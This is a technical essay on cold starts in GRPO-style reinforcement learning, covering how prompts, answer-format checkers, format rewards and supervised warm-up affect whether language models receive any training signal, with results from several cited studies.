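The untrained model scored 18.3% on HotPotQA under lenient scoring, but its success rate under the strict reward was far lower. The best evidence is the HotPotQA run at a fifth of the usual learning rate, which barely changed the model and earned the strict reward about once in 25,000 rollouts. A similar run on MuSiQue had no success in 257 of its 312 batches, which implies about one success in 10,500 rollouts. If these rates are close to those of the untrained model, only about one in 4,600 of its HotPotQA answers that passed lenient scoring would also earn the strict reward, and about one in 760 on MuSiQue.

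By that measure, the instructions barely produced a warm start. At the usual learning rate, a HotPotQA run would at first have produced about one success every 12 batches. Yet all three runs with the strict reward began improving rapidly before batch 100.

A likely explanation is that the model could often find the answer but almost never wrote it in exactly the expected way, and that this was its main problem on every question. When a rollout used the expected way by chance, the update made the model more likely to use it on other questions too, including the many whose answers it could already find. Rare successes would help much less if the model failed because each question required a different piece of knowledge.

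Under the strict reward, the instructions still raised p from at most 10^-8 to about one in 25,000, an increase of at least 4,000 times. The 10^-8 figure may be too low, because the sample of reasoning used to estimate it could have missed a rare chain that made the expected answer much more likely. But the difference determined whether a run of a few hundred batches would see any successes.

Training was also less stable with the strict reward. With the lenient reward, validation accuracy rose until the end of training. With the strict reward, two of the three HotPotQA runs peaked and then declined, one of them from around 60% to 24.9%, and one FinQA run fell from 32.3% to 3.7% at its last evaluation. (These percentages measure the accuracy of the most common of 16 answers.) The test results come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they overstate how accurate some of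 the strict-reward runs were at the end of training.

The results for the strict reward are averages over three runs. Those for the lenient reward are averages over three runs on FinQA and two on HotPotQA, but come from a single run on MuSiQue. The three strict runs on MuSiQue varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5 points when scored on the most common of 16 answers. The lenient run was 10.6 points ahead on the same measure, which is a large gap, but one run isn't enough to measure it precisely. On FinQA the lenient reward was ahead by a similar margin with three runs of each, which makes the advantage more believable.

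The lenient reward also led because Lin and Ie used the same scoring rule for the test, so those runs trained the model on exactly what the test measured. In the strict runs, the model spent part of its training learning a format that earned no extra credit in the test.

### When the instructions were not enough

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a warmer start. Lin and Ie gave the same instructions to Qwen 3 8B, which has about 13 times as many parameters, and trained it with the strict reward, but it never earned that reward during training.

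Under lenient scoring, this model gets 18.7% on FinQA, 34.9% on HotPotQA and 26.7% on MuSiQue. These are essentially its scores before training, because no group gave a training signal and Lin and Ie had left out the penalty for drifting from the original model. So the 8B model started with about twice the small model's accuracy on two datasets and almost four times on the third, but it never received any reward.

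These runs used 16 rollouts per question instead of 32, but that can't explain the result, because two passes through the HotPotQA questions still produced almost 289,000 rollouts. None succeeded under strict scoring, so the strict p was probably below one in 96,000, though the model was right about a third of the time under lenient scoring. The small model's strict p was about one in 25,000.

The most likely cause of the failures is the exact string required for reward. A blank line before the answer tag would lose the reward, and so would a sentence of explanation. The instructions specify the tags but not the line break, and on HotPotQA and MuSiQue they don't specify a short answer, so a model can follow them sensibly and still fail every time. Greater ability doesn't help with this, and a strong habit of formatting answers differently makes failure more likely.

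As a result, the small model trained with the lenient reward scored higher on all three sets than the 8B model, which had learned nothing. The instructions had made the 8B model good enough to learn, but the checker prevented it from doing so. A developer who sees a reward of zero therefore has good reason to read some of the responses before concluding that the task is too hard.

Lin and Ie also tested Gemma 4 E4B, a model from Google. Gemma marks its reasoning with its own special tokens, so its instructions didn't have to name the thinking markers. GRPO again failed completely on bare questions, which shows that the cold start isn't unique to Qwen. With instructions and the strict reward, GRPO scored lower on FinQA and HotPotQA than Lin and Ie's own training objective did at its best from bare questions. The results for Gemma and Qwen 3 8B all come from single runs. This hardly matters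 for the 8B model's result of zero, which is based on hundreds of thousands of rollouts, but small differences between Gemma's scores could easily be due to chance.

### What the instructions supplied

A prompt can supply at least three things: a description of the task, a habit of reasoning, and an answer format the checker can read. Lin and Ie's instructions contain all three, so comparing them with bare questions shows the effect of the whole instruction but not of each part. Still, the inputs and the two rewards make some explanations of that effect more likely than others.

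The task description probably contributed little. A bare HotPotQA input consists of paragraphs under the heading "Context", followed by the word "Question" and the question itself, so a model trained to respond to users should easily work out what to do. The FinQA input is messier, with numbered rows of text and table cells, but it also ends with a labelled question. A description could matter much more for a task with less obvious inputs, such as two lists of numbers that the model has to compare in some unusual way.

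The model mostly reasoned in both conditions because thinking mode was on, so the instruction to think step by step was largely redundant. It may have changed the style or length of the reasoning, particularly on FinQA, where it included a request for brevity. In the experiment by Kojima and colleagues, by contrast, the model rarely reasoned unless prompted to. The result here therefore can't show how much a reasoning instruction would help a base model that doesn't already tend to reason.

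The form of the answer is the one thing the model couldn't infer from a bare question. Nothing in the input mentions answer tags, and there are countless other ways to finish a response. Suppose the model finds the right answer to 18.3% of the bare HotPotQA questions, as it does with instructions. Then p would be 10^-8 if the model wrote about one in 18 million of those right answers in the expected form. That rate is tiny, but it isn't absurd for a specific string that nobody has asked for.

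The small model also starts at zero on bare questions under the lenient reward. That reward seems to require the answer tags too, so the zero may not mean that the model can't find the answers without instructions. In another experiment on HotPotQA, Lin and Ie changed one of their own training methods so that it no longer trained the model on the text of the answer. The model's reasoning shrank to a one-line guess, and its accuracy under lenient scoring fell to near zero as it stopped writing well-formed tags. If a guess outside the tags doesn't count, a model that answers a bare question correctly in an ordinary sentence gets zero from both rewards.

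The zero on bare questions therefore shows that these checkers gave GRPO no reward to learn from, but it is poor evidence that the model lacked the skill. The instructions weren't essential for learning the tasks either, since the same model learned without them once Lin and Ie amplified its updates.

The difference between the strict and lenient rewards is easier to interpret because the instructions are the same for both. It shows how much depends on the exact string once the model has been told about the tags. On HotPotQA, the untrained small model succeeded on about one rollout in five under the lenient reward and one in 25,000 under the strict one. The 8B model got a good start under the lenient reward but not under the strict one.

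Two small additional experiments would help separate the remaining explanations. The first is a run with only a one-sentence instruction about the answer tags, without a task description or advice on how to reason. If the answer format is what matters, this run should earn almost as much reward at the start as the run with full instructions. The second is to have a person or another model read the untrained model's responses to bare questions and count correct answers wherever they appear. A high count would mean that the cold start was mostly due to the checker missing correct answers. A low count would mean that the instructions also helped the model find the answers.

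## When the template does not suit the model

The instructions in Lin and Ie's experiment raised the model's chance of earning reward, but added text can also lower it. A template written for one model may put a question in a form that was rare in another model's pretraining data, and the second model can then do much worse than it would on the question alone. Liu and colleagues showed this in March 2025, in the same study that measured how often base models answer a question instead of continuing it.

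### Six base models and three inputs

Three of the six base models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family: the general Qwen2.5-7B and two models specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues gave each model the 500 competition questions, which came from a collection called MATH, in three forms:

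- the bare question, with no template
- the R1 template, which is the paragraph DeepSeek used for R1-Zero
- the Qwen-Math template, which puts the question into Alibaba's chat markers and asks the model to reason step by step and write its final answer in a box (a LaTeX command that draws a frame around text)

The Llama and DeepSeek models needed a template, and they tried to answer more often with R1's template than with the bare question. The Qwen2.5 models already tried to answer every time without a template.

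An attempt can still be wrong, so Liu and colleagues also scored the two Qwen mathematics models on five benchmarks, including AIME and MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The table gives their average accuracy in percent before any reinforcement learning.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples before the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
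| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Even the template in Alibaba's own chat format lowered the 7B model's score by almost 12 points. Worked examples, the traditional way to test a base model, also produced lower scores than the question alone. The R1 template, which helped the Llama and DeepSeek models, reduced the 7B model's score to zero, although the model solved 69% of the MATH500 problems without a template.

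One paragraph about a user and an assistant is unlikely to have removed all of the model's ability to do algebra. The model may have written something other than a solution, or solved problems but put the answer where the grader didn't check. Liu and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities for the 7B model. They also used greedy decoding, where the model writes a single response and always picks its most likely next token. Training samples tokens partly at random, so a greedy score of 0.0 is compatible with a success probability, when sampling, of a few percent or of 10^-8.

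### Why bare questions might suit Qwen2.5

Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer and trained the model to predict the whole text. If so, a bare question resembles the start of a training document that continues with a solution, and adding a template makes the resemblance weaker. Without a template, the "base" model would already resemble one that has been through supervised fine-tuning.

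This would explain why the bare question beat even the Qwen-Math template, but Liu and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. They did not test it on Qwen, whose training data Alibaba has not released. They trained a Llama model on joined questions and answers, but that experiment can show only how such text affects later reinforcement learning, not whether Alibaba used it to train Qwen.

Another possible explanation is that some benchmark problems were in the training data, since a model would probably recall a memorised problem best in its original form. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes such contamination as a general danger when developers keep their training data private. Both explanations could be partly true.

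### Training under each template

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model using Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO, with each of the three inputs. They did this for four question sets: 57,000 varied mathematics problems, 12,000 MATH problems, 8,000 word problems from GSM8K, and 2,000 basic arithmetic questions.

All three inputs led to an average accuracy of about 40% when the question set was suitable. The choice of questions mattered a great deal under the R1 template, where runs on narrow sets levelled off at a lower accuracy. Under the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than the test problems, gave the best result and nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

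Liu and colleagues conclude that when the template suits the model, training mostly reinforces reasoning the model can already do, so a small set of easy questions is enough. When the template doesn't suit the model, more of the improvement has to come from the training itself, which needs a broad range of questions.

The lower plateaus also suggest that the R1 template disrupted how the 1.5B model worked through hard problems, in addition to keeping the grader from detecting its answers. A model can learn to use answer tags on any question, including basic arithmetic, so if the tags had been the only problem, the narrow sets should have worked about as well as the broad one. The model probably needed to train on hard problems to recover its ability to work through them.

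### Recovery and new gain

The untrained model scored 7.9% with the template but 33.1% on bare questions, so the fivefold rise to 40% overstates how much training improved its mathematics. About 25 points of the rise are recovery of an ability that the template had suppressed, and only the remaining 7 or so are new.

| Input during training | Before | After, about | Recovery | New gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
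| R1 template | 7.9 | 40 | 25 | 7 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 40 | 9 | 7 |
| No template | 33.1 | 40 | 0 | 7 |

By this count, nearly four fifths of the gain under the R1 template was recovery. The split compares averages, so it doesn't show that the model first regained exactly the problems it used to solve and then learned to solve others.

The same correction applies to released models. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with the Qwen-Math template and reached an average of 51.4%. That is 24.9 points above the untrained model with the same template, but only 13.2 points above the untrained model with no template. Almost half of the apparent gain disappears, even though the template came from the model's own family.

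A reward with no information about correctness can also produce some of this recovery. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded the 7B model only for writing a box. Its MATH500 accuracy rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The model had plenty to recover, since Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen-Math template had lowered its MATH500 score by 18.4 points.

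The bare question scored highest only among the inputs that Liu and colleagues tried, so a better input might shrink the new gain further. Li (2025) tested prompts as a substitute for reinforcement learning and found that simple ones helped base models surprisingly often. With one prompt, which put a solved problem before the new question, accuracy on MATH500 was 76.6% if the program stopped the model when it began another question, and 63.8% without that stop.

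None of the training runs shows that a model can recover from a score of 0.0 like the 7B model's. All the runs that compared templates used the 1.5B model, which still scored 7.9% under the R1 template. If p had been 7.9% on every question, 48% of groups of eight would have been mixed, which is enough to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model only with the Qwen-Math template, under which it initially scored 26.5%.

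Whether GRPO could improve the 7B model under the R1 template depends on the model's p with that template, which nobody has reported. If p was small enough, the template alone would have created a cold start. A greedy score near zero doesn't prove that p was that small, since one of Liu and colleagues' Llama models, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, rose from an average of 0.14% to 20.7% with reinforcement learning.

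### Learning to stop and where to put the answer

Recovery is easiest to see when the missing skill is trivial. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small base models on GSM8K after showing them two worked examples. The checker read the last answer in each response. After answering, the untrained models went on to write and answer new questions, so the last answer was often to a question the model had made up.

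Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B's last answer was correct 20% of the time. In another 41% of cases, the model answered the real question correctly and then carried on. After training it scored 79%, so about two thirds of its gain could have come from learning to stop. The other two models had much less to gain from stopping. Counting correct first answers as well, Llama-3.2-1B started at 8% and reached 23%, and Gemma-3-1B went from 3% to 12%, so most of their gain came from something other than learning to stop.

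Lyu measured a similar effect in released models by scoring the same responses twice, once with answer-reading programs from public code and once with a program that also accepts an answer stated in a sentence. Most of the public programs look for a boxed answer first. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with a program that reads only boxes and 9.8 points with the more flexible one. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the model wrote its answer.

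These models had trained on mathematics, while the multiple-choice tests covered other subjects. On MATH500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models put nearly all their answers in boxes, and the effect almost vanished. For a 32B model, only about 2% of the gain came from format, because the base model already used the box when asked. So Lyu's 82% can't be applied to mathematics scores or to larger models. It shows how large the recovery can be when the base model doesn't put its answer where the checker looks for it.

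Training can even create a mismatch between the answer format a prompt requests and the one a model uses. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-7B models that learned to mark their answers in one way on GSM8K and were then tested on MATH500. Their measured gains depended on which format the test requested and how strict the scorer was. In two runs, scores improved under one scorer but declined under the other.

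### Rewards that enforce a format

A developer can penalize a model for ignoring the requested format. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SimpleRL-Zoo* while training ten base models from several families on GSM8K and MATH. Their usual reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they gave −1 to a response that broke the format, for example by leaving its answer outside a box.

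Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the penalty, and its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format well at first, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages exploration because it applies to many correct attempts.

The GRPO formula shows how. Suppose the model tries the pencil question eight times and twice gets the right answer, 84, but doesn't box it. Three of its six wrong answers are boxed. If a boxed wrong answer gets 0, the advantages are as follows.

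| Rollout | Number | Correctness only | With the −1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box | 2 | +1.73 | −0.77 |
| Wrong, no box | 3 | −0.58 | −0.77 |
| Wrong, boxed | 3 | −0.58 | +1.29 |

With the penalty, the update makes both correct solutions less likely and all three boxed errors more likely. A weak model that rarely boxes its answers could go through many such groups before it boxes a correct one. The example fits Llama's collapse better than Qwen's later decline, because Qwen was already following the format.

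A small bonus for good formatting is less dangerous. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, February 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An unreadable answer earned 0, a readable but wrong one 0.1 and a correct one 1. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to finish within the length limit and put its answer in the tags. It started to earn the full reward only after that, by trying more combinations.

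In a group without a readable correct answer, the bonus and the penalty have the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the size of the reward cancels out. Their effects differ once the group contains such an answer. In a group with one correct answer in the right format, two wrong answers in the right format and five unreadable ones, the −1 penalty still gives the two wrong answers an advantage of +0.71. With the 0.1 bonus, their advantage is −0.15, so training no longer encourages wrong answers for being in the right format.

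The bonus also lets the model learn from groups that would otherwise give no learning signal, which can help it get past a cold start caused by format. But the bonus can't make up for correct answers that the checker fails to parse.

Some runs need no format reward. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the checker gave a reward of 1 only if the text between the answer tags matched the reference exactly. The base model usually followed the format from the start because the developers had designed a prompt that suited it, and it soon learned the rest from the reward for correctness. A strict checker becomes a serious obstacle only when the prompt doesn't already produce the right format, as with Qwen 3 8B under Lin and Ie's strict reward.

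Zeng and colleagues adapted the prompt as well as the reward. Complicated prompts often made training unstable for models that followed instructions poorly, so the team gave simpler prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models. With a simple prompt and no format penalty, Llama's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Mistral's from 5.3% to 18.6%.

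### Newer models

The finding holds for at least one newer model family. Olmo 3 reports that simple prompts greatly outperformed templates with thinking tags when training started directly from the base model. The developers had left most special formatting out of the data for the last stage of pretraining, so the tags were unfamiliar to the model. This explanation is better supported than the one for Qwen2.5 because the developers know what was in their own data.

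The evidence is mixed for Qwen3, Alibaba's next generation of models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the 8B base model already uses its chat template correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B did not stick to the template until the researchers also trained its output layer. But *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts make the 1.7B base model produce gibberish, yet *DUET* (2026) trains the same model with reinforcement learning through its chat template. If the template always produced gibberish, that training would have almost nothing to reinforce, so the two experiments probably differed in some detail of the input or the sampling.

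*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) ran a broader test, comparing six models on mathematics questions with and without their chat templates, with one worked example in both cases. The template lowered accuracy for all six, usually by a substantial amount. The sample had only 200 questions per model, but six results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The experiment involved no training, so it measured accuracy at the starting point and doesn't show how reinforcement learning would change it.

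Training doesn't always close the gap between formats either. In *R³L* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K when it put its answers in a box and 66.5% when it put them in tags. After GRPO on a different set of mathematics problems, the scores fell to 57.6% and 47.4%, and the gap grew from 7 points to 10. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the templates ended up level only when the training questions were suitable, and the questions here may not have been.

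Liu and colleagues compared several templates, with a training run for each, and none of these works repeats that full experiment on a newer base model. Developers have started to act on the result anyway. The Olmo 3 team wrote a separate prompt for each kind of task, chose it by the untrained model's pass@k, and removed the request for a boxed answer from the test prompts so that they resembled the training prompts. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trains one model on 35 templates, each with its own format reward. Its developers dropped the templates with instructions to reflect because the model's responses already contained too much self-doubt.

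## Starting from a prompt or from demonstrations

The two usual ways to raise p0 are choosing a better prompt, which takes less work, and supervised warm-up on worked demonstrations. Either can turn a cold start into a warm one, but they leave the model in different states, and the difference can still matter hundreds of updates later.

### What each method changes

A prompt changes the text that the model continues, not the model's parameters, so it makes some responses more likely only while it is present. If the developer removes an instruction about answer tags, the model answers as it did before. This makes a bad prompt easy to replace, but it also means that a prompt can only bring out behaviour the model is already capable of.

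Supervised warm-up changes the model's parameters. Because it trains on log-likelihood, it can quickly raise a very small probability without the model first having to sample a correct response. Warm-up can therefore teach the model to use a marker it has never seen or follow a procedure it has never followed, and the behavior remains without instructions in the prompt.

Someone has to produce the demonstrations, usually by running a stronger model. Training on them also makes the model less likely to reach a correct answer by some other routes, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of the demonstrated token lowers the others.

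Suppose a model starts 50% of its solutions to a certain kind of problem with algebra, 30% by listing cases and 20% by trial and error. After training on demonstrations that all use algebra, the shares might be 98%, 1% and 1%. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one attempt by trial and error then falls from 83% to 8%. If only trial and error works on some question, GRPO would quickly have sampled an attempt that could work before the training on demonstrations, but will rarely sample one afterwards.

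Researchers measure this kind of narrowing with entropy, which is zero when the model gives all its probability to one option and grows as the probability spreads over more options. In the example, the entropy of the opening move falls from 1.49 bits to 0.16. Demonstrations that use several approaches would narrow the model less.

### DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations

DeepSeek added demonstrations to R1 to avoid an unstable early phase of training and to make the responses readable. It also expected a style of reasoning designed partly by people to perform better. Lack of reward was not the reason, since R1-Zero had already learned from the same base model without demonstrations.

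To collect the thousands of long solutions, they showed a model one long worked example and asked for more like it, asked models directly for detailed answers that included reflection and checking, and took readable responses from R1-Zero. Human annotators then cleaned up the results. Each solution ended with a summary for the reader. R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning without any demonstrations, so R1 started partly from cleaned-up solutions by a model that had been trained without them.

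After this stage, but before reinforcement learning, the new model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but did worse on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then raised its AIME score most of the way to R1-Zero's. Despite the demonstrations, the model's reasoning still mixed languages during training, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

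R1 later went through a second round of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its final scores can't show what the first few thousand demonstrations contributed.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's prompts

Late in 2025, DeepSeek wanted a model that calls tools, such as a program that runs Python code, in the middle of its reasoning. It had examples of long reasoning and examples of tool calls made without reasoning first, but none that combined the two. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the developers got the first combined examples by writing a suitable system prompt, the part of the input that sets general rules for the model.

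The report prints three system prompts for the same programming question. The first tells the model to reason between thinking markers before it answers. The second explains how to call the Python tool but doesn't tell the model to reason first. The third combines them, telling the model to use the tool several times while it reasons, with at most 20 code executions, and to leave tools out of the final answer.

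This worked only some of the time. The developers concede that the resulting behaviour "may lack robustness", but the model "occasionally" produced the wanted trajectories, meaning complete records of reasoning, tool calls and results. Occasional success can be enough for reinforcement learning, but how often it happens matters a great deal, and the report gives no rate.

The prompt mattered even more because DeepSeek generated its rollouts with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. If a prompt leaves the first token of a tool call below the cut-off, the model will never call the tool at that point, no matter how many rollouts are sampled.

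The developers also filtered the tasks for one part of the training. They generated problems such as planning a three-day trip within a budget, and kept only the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task with p = 0.01 would pass this filter 63% of the time and one with p = 0.001 about 10% of the time, so some of the remaining tasks were probably still very hard. On a random sample of 50 generated tasks, an earlier version of the model solved 12% at the first attempt and 26% within four. Four attempts would have solved 40% if all 50 had been equally hard, which suggests that their difficulty varied.

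DeepSeek trained V3.2 on demonstrations as well as prompts. It first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for mathematics, programming, search and other domains. These specialists then generated demonstrations, and the final model trained on them before its own reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on one model thus produced the warm-up data for another, as it had with R1-Zero and R1. Even if a prompt works only occasionally, reinforcement learning can build on those successes to train a model that generates demonstrations.

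### When the format is new

The third system prompt worked because V3.2 already had both parts of the behaviour. A prompt has less to build on when the format is new to the model. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason in rounds. The model works on a problem for several thousand tokens, writes a summary, then continues with only the question and that summary in its context, which keeps the context short.

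The researchers added special tokens to the vocabulary to mark the summary and the earlier history. No prompt could have made the model use these tokens properly, because it had never trained on them. For the warm-up, they cut existing long solutions into segments and had another model write the summaries between them. Fine-tuning on this data taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce valid rounds. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 29.5% after fine-tuning and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. When the same starting model was instead trained with reinforcement learning to reason in one continuous text, its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 38.8%.

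Yan and colleagues also tested the model with summaries written by an outside model in place of its own. The change raised accuracy by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning but lowered it by 2.5 points afterward. This suggests that the warm-up taught the model where to put a summary, and that the model learned to write useful ones only during reinforcement learning, when its reward depended on them.

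The experiment doesn't show that a prompt would have failed at the broader task. Demonstrations were needed partly because the summaries were marked with new tokens. A developer could instead mark them with ordinary words and describe the procedure in an instruction, much as DeepSeek did for tools.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained models to write long answers from web pages. They separated the reasoning from the answer with Markdown headings, which even base models can already write. They avoided new markers because these make it harder to start from an instruction-tuned model and push training towards imitating a format.

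Even with this familiar format, earlier supervised training helped. Reinforcement learning improved the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 24.4% and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses by 29.6%, while the base model struggled to explore. But the first two models had received far more supervised training than a brief warm-up provides, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a few thousand demonstrations.

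A model can be unfamiliar with reasoning in a particular language, just as it can be unfamiliar with a marker. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) wanted an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese even when the question was in English. The model, Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B with extra pretraining on Japanese text, but it never reasoned in Japanese on four of five English benchmarks. Jinnai first fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming solutions whose reasoning another model had translated into Japanese, then trained it using GRPO with separate rewards for the format, the language and the answer.

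Without the warm-up, an average of 58% of batches had no variation in reward, so GRPO couldn't learn from them. With it, the share stayed below 7%. This is direct evidence that demonstrations can restore a missing training signal, though 42% of batches had some variation even without them. These figures come from the reward with partial credit. Jinnai found that under a strict reward, which required both the correct format and the correct answer, the model earned nothing at first.

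The same recipe failed on the original Qwen-3-8B. After warm-up and 15,000 steps of GRPO, only 6 of 192 responses contained Japanese reasoning, all on tasks that asked for Japanese. The Swallow model reached 100% in a few hundred steps. Jinnai concludes that the extra Japanese pretraining was necessary. That is plausible, but the Swallow model also had the advantage of instruction tuning that included the dataset the demonstrations came from.

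A prompt might have achieved some of this. Without further training, Qwen-3-8B never reasoned in Japanese on the English benchmarks, but it did so on 33% to 43% of questions when they were in Japanese. GRPO can reinforce a behavior that occurs this often. A developer could train with a prompt that explicitly asks for Japanese reasoning, although the model might stop reasoning in Japanese once the request is removed.

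### When the task is long

Agents that search the web or operate software have to get many steps right before they receive any reward. Suppose each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and one failed step ruins the attempt. A three-step task then has a p of 51%, but a thirty-step task has a p of 0.12%. If warm-up raises the success rate per step to 0.95, p rises to 86% on the short task and to 21% on the long one, where it is more than 170 times as high as before. Real agents can often recover from a bad step, so the actual effect is smaller, but a modest gain in reliability still helps more on a long task.

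Practice roughly follows this pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, surveyed work on training research agents and found that about half the papers skipped warm-up. One was Search-R1, which relied on a prompt of a few sentences. The prompt specifies the tags for reasoning, search queries and the answer, and allows any number of searches. The training questions came from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, where a few searches are usually enough. A reward for the final answer alone was sufficient.

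WebSailor, by contrast, trained its agent on questions that hide the names and dates a searcher would normally look up, so the agent has to follow many uncertain leads. Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reached much higher final performance with a modest warm-up than without one. They explain that early rewards were extremely sparse because the tasks took many turns and relied heavily on tools. The base models had up to 72 billion parameters, so size evidently didn't remove the problem.

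Search length alone doesn't determine whether a warm-up is needed. ASearcher also trained agents on very long searches, and the survey lists it as having no warm-up. One of its two starting models was QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason at length. Such a model can do much of what a warm-up would teach.

### When demonstrations lower the starting point

Most developers who skip warm-up and start from an instruction-tuned model still benefit from demonstrations, because the model's maker trained it on them. These developers then have to decide whether to add a few thousand more, which may be worse than those the model has already learned from.

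Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VisionThink*, ran into this problem with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-tuned model that takes images as input. They wanted it to save computation by starting with a reduced image, which used a quarter of the usual visual tokens, and requesting a sharper version only when needed. They tried reinforcement learning both directly and after a warm-up on 2,000 or 8,000 demonstrations, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the reasoning and the requests. The table gives scores on four visual question-answering tests. The original model received every image at full resolution.

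| Model | RealWorldQA | MMVet | ChartQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.6 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 95.1 |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 67.1 | 68.5 | 79.8 | 94.4 |
| After 2,000 demonstrations | 47.2 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 92.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 52.8 | 62.3 | 77.7 | 93.0 |
| After 8,000 demonstrations | 36.5 | 60.5 | 76.8 | 90.5 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 55.8 | 66.2 | 79.2 | 92.5 |

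The demonstrations lowered all four scores before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then more than made up the loss on MMVet but recovered only part of it on the other three tests, and the warmed-up models finished behind the directly trained ones on all four. The gap was widest, at more than 11 points, on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. The warmed-up models also finished behind on three further benchmarks, except for a lead of 0.2 points in one case. Yang and colleagues blame the narrow coverage of their demonstrations compared with Alibaba's own data. The result is therefore evidence against these particular demonstrations, and a broader set might have done less damage.

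Direct training worked only with the right prompt. The researchers wrote two prompts that asked the model to output a short tag to request a sharper image. The model rarely did, and by the end of training it always answered without requesting one. The prompt that worked came from Alibaba's guide to the model and described the request as a function call, a format the model had probably seen in earlier training.

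With the failed prompts, the model still earned reward because it could answer many questions from the blurred image, but it didn't ask for a better one. When every rollout in a group answers immediately, the group may contain both right and wrong answers, but comparing them can't show whether asking for a better image would have helped. So a run can be warm overall but still cold for the behaviour the developer wants to teach.

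A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee useful demonstrations either. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on the trajectories of Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that completed 53% of purchases correctly in WebShop, a simulated online store. The small models' scores fell from between 24% and 43% before fine-tuning to between 15% and 19% after it. They tended to keep searching until their turns ran out, without buying anything, apparently because they had learned to search like the larger model but not when to stop.

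On customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, demonstrations from the same expert helped all three models, in one case raising success from 24.5% to 50.4%. A developer therefore can't predict from the expert's own score whether its demonstrations will help. Testing the fine-tuned model on a few hundred attempts would have revealed the WebShop failure before anyone spent money on reinforcement learning.

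### Equal scores, unequal gains

A warm-up can raise the starting score yet leave less room for improvement. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared ordinary supervised warm-up with on-policy distillation. In ordinary warm-up, a small student model imitates complete responses by a larger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position.

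Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "because" 60% of the time and "although" 40% of the time. A single demonstration contains only one of these words, so the student learns to favour that one. In on-policy distillation, the student sees both words with their probabilities. With unlimited demonstrations, the two methods would teach the same proportions here, but long responses rarely repeat, so a student learning from demonstrations usually sees only one continuation of a given passage. The distilled student also trains on its own sentences, including clumsy ones the teacher would never write.

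The tasks were open-ended questions about health and science. A language model graded each response against a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. Because responses could earn partial credit, even direct reinforcement learning had some reward to learn from, so the experiment mainly tested how warm-up affects later learning. The table gives scores, out of 1, on health questions the models hadn't trained on.

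| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up only | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| On-policy distillation only | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
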